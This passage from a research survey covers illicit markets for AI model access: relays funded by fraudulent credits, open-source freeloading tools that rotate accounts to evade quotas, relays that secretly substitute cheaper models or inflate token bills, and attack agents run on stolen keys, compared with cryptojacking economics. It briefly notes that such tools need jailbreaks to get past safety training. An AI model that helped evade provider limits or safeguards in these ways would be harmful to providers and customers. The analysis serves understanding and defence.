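Poison Claude, the cut-price service from the previous section with nearly 900 active users, is unusually open about its supply. According to Okta's *free tokens for sale*, the service explains on its website that it pools Amazon cloud accounts that come with $100 of bonus credit. It routes each request to one of these accounts, charges the customer 5-15% of the official price and accepts only cryptocurrency.

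At those prices, $100 of credit brings in between $5 and $15. The operator has to obtain each account for less than that, so someone must be able to create accounts cheaply and in large numbers. If the 872 active users each drew $200 of use a month, the service would need about 1,750 accounts a month. Amazon offered a second $100 of credit for completing certain tasks in the account, and claiming it on every account would halve that number.

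Okta thinks the accounts probably came from fraudulent registrations. It did not trace them individually, so some may have belonged to real people who sold credit they did not need.

Credits for start-ups are much larger than Amazon's $100 bonuses. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000, and Anthropic offers between $25,000 and $100,000. One maximum Google grant equals 3,500 of the Amazon bonuses, so an operator who obtained one could avoid most of the work of creating accounts. Ecomagent, a similar service with under 1,000 users, said it used start-up credits to sell discounted Claude models. Its claim is plausible but unconfirmed. An example in its documentation contained an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but Okta's own test of the service produced no such identifier.

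Other companies have seen similar sign-up fraud. Hou and colleagues cite a report that attackers created thousands of accounts at Kilo Code, a coding service, to claim free credits, and then resold the accounts or routed other people's requests through them. They also cite an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which suspected multiple-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies. This figure measures sign-ups rather than use, so it could greatly understate the effect of a few accounts that run continuously.

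After Okta reported Poison Claude, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the service's main site. By mid-July 2026, Cloudflare had declined to act against a second address the service used.

### Software that repackages free access

Anyone who wants to run such a service can start from free code. Hou and colleagues' *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, the first systematic study of that code, defines freeloading as taking free access meant for a provider's own website or app and offering it through a separate API, so that other programs can use it. One project, Chipotlai Max, does this with the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot so that people can use it to write software.

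The researchers began with 100 GitHub projects, of which 76 met the definition. Using features of those 76, they searched GitHub more widely and found 5,032 candidates, of which 1,216 offered a standard interface for other programs. They then had an AI coding agent trace where each request went and check whether the answer came back. They also checked whether the access was free, and reviewed every project that passed. The final set contained 513 projects.

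They also checked a random sample of 100 rejected candidates and found that two should have been included. If the same 2% rate applies to all of the roughly 4,500 rejected candidates, the search missed about 90 projects. This estimate is based on only two cases, so the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

The researchers found 1,588 "inference paths" to 64 services in the 513 projects. A path is one route a request can take from the project's own interface to a model and back. A project can have many paths, so the count reflects the variety of the code, not how often anyone uses it.

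Of the 513 projects, 477 (93.0%) dated from 2026. Monthly creation rose from 41 in July to 78 in August and 91 in September, then slipped to 84 in October. Some of this rapid growth is surely real, but a search in November 2026 would miss earlier projects that their owners or GitHub had removed, so it understates how many were created in the past. Many projects also become inactive quickly. Of the 199 that the researchers could follow for three full months after the month of creation, 110 had no further changes to their code.

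Most of the projects attract very little interest. The median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a like, while ten projects had 89% of all stars. The most popular ones build free access into broader tools, such as programs for managing many accounts. A provider that tracked the top ten would cover most of the visible interest. However, 90 of the projects share code with others, so a project that is shut down could quickly reappear under another name.

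The most common source was DeepSeek's website, which 105 projects could use, followed by Gemini (86), Alibaba's Qwen (57) and ChatGPT (37). DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese, so developers in China can reach them without a relay, and the attraction must be free use through an API. Geographic bans therefore explain only part of the demand for this software.

### Account rotation and the providers' terms

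In 83.2% of the paths, the software imitates the requests that the provider's website or app sends. In the rest, it operates a browser or the provider's app. In half of all the paths, the software also repackages the conversation history so that a website designed for people can serve another program.

Account selection or rotation appears on 304 paths (19.1%). One project, Antigravity-Tools-LS, keeps a pool of free accounts for Google's coding tool Antigravity. For each request, it skips inactive accounts and picks the first with quota remaining for the chosen model. Ten accounts with 50 free requests each can therefore handle 500 requests through one service.

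The code supports this in 19.1% of paths, provided that someone supplies several accounts. The figure doesn't measure how many people do. A hobbyist may use the same software with a single account and never exceed the limit.

Providers' terms forbid most of what these projects do. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices studied. Counting partial restrictions, 57 restricted automated access and 50 restricted passing the service on to others. Only 35 restricted using multiple accounts or claiming free offers repeatedly, which pooled allowances depend on. Some of the other 27 could object under a different rule, such as a ban on getting around usage limits.

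The study shows that software for reselling free access is plentiful and easy to copy, but not what proportion of the relays described by Qian and Lenhard use it. It doesn't measure traffic or revenue, and it doesn't cover stolen keys or shared paid plans, except where stolen accounts supply free use.

### Relays that serve a different model

A relay's operator controls both the answer and the model name that customers see. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers came from the named model. They studied relays that sell access in restricted regions without disclosing where it comes from, which they call shadow APIs.

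The researchers looked for shadow APIs in the published code of papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 relied on at least one shadow API. Searching GitHub for the same addresses eventually led to 17 services and 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished.

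They then tested three of the 17 in depth. They ordered eight models from each, giving 24 combinations of relay and model (endpoints), and compared them with the official versions. They mainly used a fingerprinting program, which sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed to match the model they were sold as. In a trial on endpoints whose true models were known, the program wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model. At that rate, 24 endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the eleven mismatches are probably real.

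The 45.83% doesn't mean that nearly half of customers got a worse model, however. Sorting the published results by what the fingerprint matched gives a more mixed picture:

| Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| The model ordered | 10 |
| The model ordered, but with unusually different answers | 3 |
| A newer or larger model from the same developer | 4 |
| An older release of the same model | 1 |
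| A weaker model | 6 |

Some of the six downgrades, a quarter of the total, were blatant. Two relays sold GPT-5, but the answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In two other cases, customers ordered DeepSeek's reasoning model and apparently got its ordinary chat model. The four apparent upgrades are harder to explain. An operator may have found it simpler to use fewer models, or the program may have confused closely related ones.

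Even when the model matched the one advertised, the answers could be worse. All three relays appeared to serve the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% through the relays, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators may have reduced the model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before answering, to save money.

Later accounts have overstated these findings. Qian writes that the researchers audited 17 services, but they tested only three. SOCRadar, a security company, says that relays swap models "in nearly half of calls". That claim may be based on the 45.83% figure, but Zhang and colleagues counted endpoints and did not measure how often any relay swapped models across its calls.

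### A test of 20 relays

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more relays with newer models. They chose 20 services that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged on average at least 5% less than the official price, and the other ten charged about the same or more. They asked each model 25 questions, five times each, that the real model could answer but at least two cheaper models usually got wrong.

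In the first round, seven of the ten cheap relays gave significantly different results from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the ten other relays. With a sample this small, a gap at least this big would appear about 7% of the time even if price made no difference. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, they flagged six of nine cheap relays and again two of the ten others. The second round mostly covered the same services, so it adds little evidence about relays in general.

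The worst results were far too low to be due to chance. One relay's "Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the real model answered all of them correctly. Wu and colleagues don't conclude that the operator swapped the model, because added instructions or changed settings can also reduce accuracy. Another relay, which charged the official price, passed the test for Astra in the first round but failed it in the second. Some of its answers wrongly stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same questions were correct. This is consistent with the relay sending some of its traffic to an older model.

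A relay could also replace a quarter of its answers with those of a closely related model and would probably still pass the test. To check this, the researchers mixed real and substitute answers in known proportions. When a quarter of the Opus answers came from Claude Haiku, a cheap model, the test detected the substitution every time. When a quarter of the Astra answers came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, it detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

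The two studies seem to conflict on whether price is a guide to quality. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy, and say this refutes the idea that more expensive relays are more faithful. Their sample of 24 endpoints from three sellers is too small to refute it, because they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that cheap relays are worse on average. For a buyer, the most important finding is that paying more doesn't guarantee the real model, and both studies support it.

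Neither sample is typical of the cheapest Chinese relays. Wu and colleagues only tested relays that had an English interface and accepted cards or PayPal, and they sent all their requests from the United States. Zhang and colleagues' three relays sometimes charged more than the official price. A relay offering 95% off may be worse than any relay in these samples, or it may get its accounts cheaply.

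### Extra tokens and disabled tools

Wu and colleagues also checked the relays' billing by sending identical requests to the relays and the official API and comparing the input token counts. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens than the official API. In one example, the official API reported 36 tokens and three relays reported about 4,400.

One innocent explanation is that the relay added its own hidden instructions to each request, which the model then had to process. Most of the surplus appeared as cached text, as expected if the same instructions came with every request. But the relay also produces the usage report, so it could have invented the extra tokens.

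Six relays let customers check their balance automatically, and at all six the charge matched the reported usage to the cent. One of the six was also among the five with large surpluses. It applied its advertised prices correctly, but to an unexplained number of tokens, so a customer who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

The effect depends heavily on the length of the request. An extra 4,400 tokens makes the input of a 36-token question more than 120 times as long, but adds only about 4% to the input of a coding agent that sends 100,000 tokens at a time.

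The researchers were also concerned about tool use, in which a model sends the user's software requests to do things such as search the web or run a program. Users can forbid these requests. In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 requests, 24 of them from one relay, even though the researchers had turned tools off. Each request named a harmless dummy tool that the researchers had defined. None appeared in the second round. A faulty translation between formats could have caused the earlier requests.

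The researchers also checked 3,332 answers to ordinary programming requests for tampering by the relays, such as a suspicious download added to the instructions, and confirmed none. They did not test long sessions in which an agent handles passwords and runs commands, where an attack would be more profitable.

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, where a bad car is a "lemon". Buyers who can't tell a good car from a lemon will pay only an average price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so they stop selling. The average quality then falls, buyers offer even less, and eventually most of the cars for sale are lemons. Zhang and colleagues see the same conditions among relays, where the operator knows which model answered and the customer sees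 only a name and a price.

Suppose an honest relay spends 12 cents to supply a dollar's worth of Claude. A dishonest relay pays the same for Claude but sends half its requests to a model that costs a tenth as much, so it spends 6.6 cents on average. It can charge 10 cents and make a profit, while the honest relay would lose 2 cents at that price. The honest relay has to start cheating, leave the market, or find a way to prove that its product is better.

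Substitution also means that the advertised discount overstates the real one. A fair comparison sets what the customer paid against the official price of what the customer received. For a relay that advertises 80% off:

| What the relay does | Real price, as a share of list price | Real discount |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the model ordered and counts tokens honestly | 20% | 80% |
| Sends half the requests to a model at a tenth of the price | 36% | 64% |
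| Does the same and bills for 25% more tokens than it used | 45% | 55% |
| Sends every request to a model at a tenth of the price | 200% | None |

In the last case, the customer pays twice what the cheap model would cost from its own provider.

Even an honest relay can cost more than its discount suggests. Qian points out that relays that keep switching accounts lose the discount on cached text. In the first section's example, a step costs 2 cents with caching and 80 cents without it. A relay that charges 10% of the normal rate but loses the cache would charge 8 cents for that step, four times what a direct customer pays. The customer would still save on new text and on the model's answers, so whether the relay is cheaper overall depends on the mix of repeated text, new text and answers.

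Akerlof's argument doesn't apply fully, because a relay's customers buy repeatedly. Someone who programs with a model every day will probably notice if it gets worse and switch to another relay. Chinese users even have a word for a model that seems to have been "dumbed down". Some websites now test whether a relay serves the model it claims, and several sellers display "verification passed" badges. These tests and badges help only if a relay can't recognise a test and use its best model to answer it. Community lists rank relays by price and uptime, which are much easier to rank than quality, so the lists may favour relays that cheat.

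A low price is also an uncertain sign of stolen access. A 90% discount could come from a stolen key, a shared plan, free credits or a cheaper model sold under a false name. The discount indicates much about what the relay pays for access only if the relay verifiably delivers the model it advertises. Even then, it doesn't distinguish theft from shared plans or free credits.

### Whether relays sell their customers' data

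Relay operators can also read everything that passes through their services. Qian reports that several Chinese developers think the operators' real business is selling logs of customers' conversations, with cheap tokens used to attract those customers. Records of a strong model solving real programming problems would be valuable for training another model. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear source circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

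Qian says it remains unverified whether relay operators sell logs systematically, and to whom, but she argues that prices of 5-10% of the official rate require this extra income. Poison Claude's business suggests otherwise, because it charges 5-15% and free credits could make those prices profitable without any sale of data, as long as the accounts are cheap enough. The operator may still sell the logs, since doing so would cost almost nothing.

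### Buyers who train rival models

Some customers want the models' answers as training data. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Companies often distill their own models, but US providers prohibit customers from using distillation to build competing models.

Qian reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of coordinated distillation and said that a single proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. A White House memo in April referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably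 with the Chinese government's awareness.

These are accusations by a competitor and by a rival government. Anthropic can see which accounts behave alike, but a relay hides who is behind each request. Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House misread the market by treating the proxies as something a few labs designed for distillation, when most customers are ordinary developers. The two views are compatible, because a lab could buy from the same relays as everyone else. Its requests would then be mixed with those of students and programmers, and the number of fraudulent accounts in a network would greatly overstate the amount of distillation.

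Price probably matters less to these buyers than to students. A billion output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $40,000 at list price and $4,000 from a relay that charges a tenth. Saving $36,000 makes little difference to a company that trains frontier models, although it would add up over many billions of tokens. The agencies say that the companies cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. But since September 2025, Anthropic has also barred any business more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. A Chinese lab can't lawfully open an account at any price, so access and concealment are likely to be worth more to it than the discount.

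A lab also has more to lose from substitution. If a relay secretly answers with Qwen, a student gets a weaker essay, but a lab that wanted Claude's reasoning fills its training data with output from another Chinese model. The agencies say the companies use elaborate quality checks to detect countermeasures by US providers. The same checks could expose a relay that substitutes models, which would make large buyers harder to fool than individuals.

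The routes listed in the agencies' summary are ordinary APIs, cloud platforms, services that combine several providers' models, transfer stations and shared subscriptions, but not stolen keys. Some transfer stations may use stolen keys without telling their customers, so a lab could be using them unknowingly. But a stolen key's owner may block it at any moment, so accounts created for the purpose would usually serve a long campaign better.

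## Hacking tools that run on stolen inference

Most of the customers described so far wanted conversation, code or pictures. In 2026, security firms began to report that people were also using stolen model access to run AI agents that look for ways into computer systems. In these agents, a model chooses a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. The most direct evidence comes from two tools. Bitsight, a security company, found one for sale on a criminal forum, and Sysdig found the other running on an exposed server.

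### A scanner that needs the buyer's stolen keys

*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Bitsight found a tool called MONST3R-AI on sale while studying thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. The seller markets it as an autonomous platform for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. The seller provides no model, so buyers enter stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, set a budget cap and supply a list of targets.

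This differs from the wrapper chatbots, whose price included the use of a model. The seller of MONST3R-AI doesn't have to steal anything and loses nothing when a provider blocks a key. Buyers carry that risk, so they have a reason to keep acquiring keys. Bitsight predicts that criminals will start selling stolen keys solely for use in scanners like this one.

A budget cap seems odd in a tool whose users don't pay for the inference. It may keep spending low enough that the key's owner doesn't notice, or it may be left over from software written for honest testers.

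Pogorelec writes that the arrangement gets around the provider's safety training. A stolen key can't do that by itself, so the tool must either include a jailbreak or keep to requests a legitimate tester might make.

Little is known about how well MONST3R-AI works. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 scanned machines, or about five per machine, but the figures come from the seller's own dashboard and Bitsight can't verify them. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate, but that depends on how serious the accurate ones are. A scanner's "finding" can be a serious security hole or just an outdated program, and free scanners have long found outdated programs without using a model. Pogorelec doesn't report the tool's price, how many people bought it or any confirmed victims.

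### The tool that Sysdig captured

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack program that Sysdig saw in use. Someone had connected the program to an Ollama server that its owner had left open to the internet. The first session began on 12 June 2026 and lasted about eight and a half hours. Three more sessions on 14 June lasted roughly six and a half hours in total.

The program used the model to identify the software on a target, match it to known flaws, write code to test those flaws, and search captured files for passwords. The password search made well over a hundred calls, more than any other stage. Because the program sent its full instructions with every request, Sysdig could reconstruct the whole design. Sysdig could also see the developer add stages during the first day and rewrite others.

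Every target was on a private network. Two were made-up applications the developer had set up for practice, and some addresses matched those of HackTheBox, a training service for penetration testers. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, but notes that using someone else's server without permission is still illegal. Sysdig saw someone building an attack tool that ran on stolen inference, but did not see it used against a real victim.

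The developer probably saved little money. The program requested at least seven models by name, including four open-weight models. Three of those four had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Only the fourth, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama with its safeguards removed, would have needed expensive hardware. The program also requested three commercial models, which an Ollama server doesn't supply, so Clark reasonably infers that the developer had taken a tool designed for several suppliers and switched it to a free supplier.

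### What it costs to attack one target

Stealing access saves much more money when an agent uses a top commercial model on many targets. Clark says the captured tool made "hundreds of model calls per attack". Each call may include instructions, earlier results and the text of a web page, so an agent can use far more tokens on one target than a person uses in a day of chatting.

This rough cost estimate assumes that the agent makes 300 calls per target, each with 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. That comes to 6 million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens per target. The table uses the Claude Fable 5.2 prices from the first section and the prices Pogorelec reports for GLM, a family of Chinese open-weight models. GLM input costs $1.12 per million tokens from the official API and $0.053 from the reseller CloseRouter. Pogorelec gives no output price for GLM, so the estimate assumes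 that output costs five times as much as input, as it does on Fable.

| Source of the model | Cost per target | Cost of 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 at list price, nothing cached | $54.00 | $540,000 |
| Fable 5.2 at list price, 90% of input cached | $11.88 | $118,800 |
| GLM from the official API | $7.56 | $75,600 |
| GLM from CloseRouter | $0.36 | about $3,600 |
| Stolen key | nothing beyond the price of the key | the same, while keys last |

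Even with caching, one target on Fable costs as much as 330 of the short exchanges in the first section, but the cost depends heavily on the size of the calls. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check code that exploits them. If it sent 5,000 prompts the size of the first section's example, they would have cost only $180.

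An attacker who pays for tokens makes money only if the average income per target exceeds the cost per target. Suppose one target in 1,000 yields $5,000, an average of $5 per target. With Fable at list price and caching, the attacker loses $6.88 per target, so a large campaign isn't worth running. With stolen keys, a campaign against 10,000 targets brings in $50,000, minus the price of the keys. Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint says in Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity* that when automation makes each try cheap, "attackers can afford to fail repeatedly".

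On the same figures, an attacker could afford the campaign without theft. With GLM from CloseRouter, it would make $4.64 per target, only 36 cents less than with a free key, if CloseRouter serves the real model and GLM succeeds as often as Fable. If Fable instead succeeded once in 400 targets, the average income would be $12.50 per target, enough to cover Fable's list price.

Attackers can also drop unpromising targets early. If the agent stopped after ten calls on 19 out of 20 targets, the average cost per target on Fable would fall from $11.88 to about 97 cents. Free inference therefore matters most to people who attack many low-value targets with an expensive model. The token bill would matter little to a gang that spends weeks on one company in the hope of a large ransom.

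Still, SecurityBrief reports Google's view that the cost of premium models and large-scale computing is driving the theft and resale of AI accounts. The $600,000 of use that thieves took from METR with one stolen key would cover scanning about 50,000 targets at $11.88 each. METR (2026) explains that the model's developer had given it the credits for free, so the account had no natural spending limit, and METR couldn't set one on the key. Its staff were also used to very heavy traffic from their own experiments. Such an account would suit an attack tool well, but METR doesn't say what the thieves used it for, and they may have resold the access.

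### Hiding who is asking

A stolen key also hides the attacker's identity. As in the Storm-2139 case, a provider that traces the misuse to an account finds the victim. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) lists this anonymity as part of the value of stolen AI keys, which criminals collect in bulk. The keys give access without registration, and anyone with several can continue after a provider revokes one. In 2024, Sysdig had already listed people banned from AI services among the buyers of stolen access.

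The provider still receives every prompt sent with a stolen key and can look for the same instructions arriving through different accounts. A gateway makes this harder by mixing many users' requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that software for combining accounts can hide individual patterns of use from safety monitoring.

Google's own examples, though, mostly involve accounts that attackers open or share rather than steal. A China-linked group that Google calls UNC6201 tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another, UNC5673, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Disposable accounts offer much of the anonymity of stolen ones, but they take some effort to create, and providers can tighten sign-up checks.

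No AI company sees the prompts sent to an exposed server, but whoever monitors the server can read them, as Sysdig did. The developer doesn't seem to have worried much about being identified, since all four sessions came from home internet connections in India.

A hijacked cloud account gives an attacker more control, because the attacker can run an open-weight model there without any model provider being able to monitor the requests or ban the user. The cloud's owner pays for the computing. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects another China-linked group, UNC6508, of installing such a model inside clouds it had broken into.

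An attacker can also use a hijacked cloud to disguise the attack itself. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an apparently profit-seeking attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud and set up a team of AI agents there, which compromised thousands of credentials belonging to others. The traffic reportedly looked legitimate because it came from the organisation's own addresses. This hid the attacker from the targets, whereas a stolen key hides the attacker from the model's provider.

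### Whether stolen inference has reached real victims

To show that stolen inference powers attacks, a case needs evidence both that the model access was stolen and that the agent attacked someone. The best-known cases of 2026 each lack something:

| Case | Was the model access stolen? | Did an agent attack real targets? |
|---|---|---|
| MONST3R-AI | Yes, if buyers use it as advertised | Only the seller says so |
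| The tool on the exposed server | Yes, the developer used a stranger's server | No, only practice targets |
| An intrusion that Sysdig documented in May | Unknown, because the model ran elsewhere | Yes, the agent reached an internal database |
| Google's six-hour campaign | Unclear who paid for the model | Yes, it took thousands of credentials |
| METR's stolen key | Yes | Unknown |

The table makes it look likely that some attackers run agents on stolen model access, since people steal access in large amounts and attackers are known to use agents. But five cases can't show how often this happens or whether the attacks would have gone ahead without the theft. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* links stolen keys only in general terms to services like Xanthorox, which also included an open-source attack framework called Hexstrike AI.

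Most of this evidence comes from security companies, whose reports Hughes and colleagues distrust. Clark's account is easier to assess than Bitsight's because Sysdig published much of what it captured and states that the targets were private. Bitsight's finding is based largely on an advertisement, and sellers on criminal forums have often exaggerated or delivered nothing.

Counts of forum posts are weak evidence of how much criminals use AI. Bitsight found that mentions of AI agents, MCP and "indirect prompt injection" rose 67% over its study period. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read, so part of that rise concerns attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them. Flashpoint reported a 1,500% increase in illicit discussion of AI between November and December 2025. Criminals' use of AI is very unlikely to have grown sixteenfold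 in a month, so the increase probably reflects a surge in discussion rather than in use.

Many would-be buyers also lack the skill to use what they buy. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller of keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok who quickly attracted interest. It also describes forum members asking one another for help with basic setup. A packaged tool that needs only keys, a budget and a list of targets could remove much of that difficulty. If MONST3R-AI works roughly as advertised, it would help unskilled attackers more than experts, who can build their own tools.

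Attackers may also use agents to find more model access. In May 2026, two months after the theft of its key, METR learned that apparently profit-seeking hackers were targeting it and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used agents heavily to search its public systems for weaknesses, and METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR doesn't report which models the attackers used or who paid for them, so it's unclear whether they were using stolen inference to look for more.

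## Cryptojacking: stolen computing without customers

Cryptojackers mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. They don't need customers because the cryptocurrency is already money, whereas a thief who steals inference has to use it or find someone who will pay for it. Cryptojacking is still the usual comparison for LLMjacking, which Sysdig called "the new cryptomining" in February 2026. In both crimes, someone else pays for the computing. Researchers have measured cryptojacking far better than LLMjacking, because many payments to miners are public.

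### How mining pays

Mining is a guessing contest in which computers repeatedly run a scrambling function, called a hash, on a batch of recent payments plus a changing number, until one of them gets a result below a target. The winner adds the batch to the currency's shared ledger and receives new coins. When more computing power joins, the network lowers the target to keep the supply of new coins steady. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and pays members in proportion to their work.

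A botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator's control, can join a pool too. *Botcoin* (Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2014) was the first large-scale study of botnets that mined Bitcoin. Huang (2017), in *Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities and Uncover Potential Identities of Actors*, reprints it and gives a formula for a botnet's daily revenue in dollars:

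Revenue per day = 86,400 × *R* × *D* × *U*

*R* is the computing power in millions of hashes per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. *D* is the number of bitcoins a miner can expect per million hashes, which falls as mining gets harder. *U* is the dollar price of a bitcoin.

Through most of 2012 and early 2013, a cheap PC computing 4 million hashes a second could earn over a cent a day mining bitcoin. By late November 2013, it earned about 0.3 cents a day, so 10,000 of them earned $31. Earnings fell even though a bitcoin had reached about $1,100, because people with specialised machines had joined and made mining much harder. In August 2013, a PC computing 10 million hashes a second would have needed more than 400 years on average to win a block of new coins by itself, and four years later it would have needed over 10 million.

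### What the Bitcoin botnets earned

To find the botnets, Huang and his co-authors ran malware in isolated environments and looked for the messages that miners exchange with pools. They found over 2,000 mining programs. They then extracted the account names, asked pool operators where the payments went, and traced them through Bitcoin's public ledger.

The ten operations they found earned at least $118,000 from hundreds of thousands of infected computers. That total appears to leave out DLoad.asia, which a pool operator roughly estimated had mined 10,000 bitcoins. Those bitcoins were worth about $10,000 when the botnet mined them, and would have been worth over $10 million by the end of November 2013.

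Most operators probably missed this rise. The operators of ZeroAccess, one of the largest botnets of the time, sent more than 90% of their traceable mining income to currency exchanges, typically within about a week.

### Ten campaigns that out-earned the rest

As Bitcoin returns fell, criminals turned to mining other coins. Kaspersky's *Mining botnets are back infecting thousands of PCs* (2017) reports that the company's security products protected about 205,000 users from miners in 2013 and 701,000 in 2014. Monero later became the favourite because ordinary processors can mine it competitively and its ledger hides who pays whom.

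That secrecy prevented researchers from tracing payments as they had with Bitcoin. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, used the pools' records instead, since many pools publish how much they have paid each wallet. The researchers collected 4.5 million malware samples, kept the 1.2 million connected with mining, and extracted the wallet addresses. They then grouped samples that shared a wallet, server or other infrastructure into campaigns.

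They found 2,235 campaigns that had mined about 741,000 Monero coins, or 4.37% of all those in circulation. They valued these at $58 million. The ten largest campaigns mined 60% of the coins, and one, which the researchers named Freebuf, mined 22%. At the other end, 2,013 campaigns (90%) earned less than 100 coins each, or $5,400 at the researchers' average price. (The paper's text puts this share at 99%, but its table of campaigns gives 90%.)

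The total is probably too low, because some mining pools don't publish their payments. Earnings may also be less concentrated than they look, since the grouping could count several criminals who rented the same infrastructure as one campaign.

The dollar figures also depend heavily on when each campaign was paid. One campaign earned 22,520 coins worth about $5 million, while another earned 21,389 coins worth only $42,000. Where they could, the researchers used the coin's value on the day of payment, but they didn't know when the criminals sold the coins.

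### When mining stopped paying

Monero's developers periodically change its hash function so that nobody can profit for long from building specialised machines. Each change forces everyone mining Monero to update their software, which is harder for someone who has hidden it on thousands of strangers' computers. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil report that about 72% of campaigns had stopped by the change in April 2018, 89% by the one in October and 96% by the one in March 2019.

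They suggest that more frequent changes could deter criminals. The percentages overstate how well this works, because they are cumulative and include campaigns that would have ended anyway. Almost two-thirds of all campaigns lasted less than a year. A change can also cut off the thief's income while the victim keeps losing electricity, because an outdated miner continues to run and produce worthless results.

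Browser mining collapsed at about the same time. Coinhive, a legal service, supplied code that website owners could add to their pages to mine Monero on visitors' computers, and it kept 30% of the coins. Many owners didn't tell their visitors, and attackers planted the code on other people's sites.

Coinhive closed on 8 March 2019, saying the service "isn't economically viable anymore". It blamed a change to Monero's software. The coin had also lost up to 85% of its value in a year. Later in 2019, Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues rechecked 2,770 websites that an earlier study had caught mining, and found that only 24 still were (*Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, 2020). Those 24 used eight mining scripts, which the researchers then found on 632 sites.

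The closure alone can't explain the 99% drop. Some sites would have stopped mining because of the low coin price, and 92 of the 500 sites checked more closely had shut down completely. Judging by the 632 sites, a study that revisits old sites will also miss most of the new ones.

*A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) describes an earlier episode with a different result. When companies began blocking Coinhive, site operators seem to have moved to lesser-known services that did the same thing. Perhaps operators looked for another supplier while mining paid well and gave up when it didn't. If resellers of inference behave similarly, closing one gateway would deter them less than making the whole trade unprofitable.

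### Where the $53 figure comes from

The best-known estimate of the damage from mining in the cloud, from Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022), is that victims are billed $53 for every $1 the criminal makes. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) explains the calculation. Sysdig traced about 40 Monero coins, worth $8,100 in April 2022, to ten wallets belonging to TeamTNT, a group that attacked poorly protected cloud servers. It then tested various types of rented Amazon server and found that mining one coin would cost about $11,000. Mining all the coins would therefore cost roughly $430,000, or 53 times what they were worth.

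This estimate isn't based on any victim's actual bill. TeamTNT often broke into servers that were already running, and a miner that uses a server's spare capacity may slow it down without adding to the bill. The full $11,000 applies only if the attacker starts new servers or causes the cloud to add them automatically. Lang writes that Sysdig believes TeamTNT would want to start new servers, but doesn't report that TeamTNT did.

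The ratio also changes with the price of Monero. The roughly 39 coins were worth $8,100, or about $207 each. If the price doubled and mining became no harder, the ratio would fall to about 27.

A similar ratio for a reseller of inference is 1 divided by *s*, where *s* is the share of list price that the reseller collects.

| Case | Victims' loss | Criminal's income | Loss per $1 of income |
|---|---|---|---|
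| ZeroAccess botnet | $19,710 of electricity | $8,291 | $2.40 |
| BMControl botnet | $65,043 of electricity | $46,301 | $1.40 |
| TeamTNT | $430,000 of cloud charges | $8,100 | $53 |
| The $30 role-play pass | at least $4,777 a day at list price | $216-$432 a day | $11-$22 |
| A gateway selling stolen access at 40-60% off | $1 at list price | 40-60 cents | $1.70-$2.50 |

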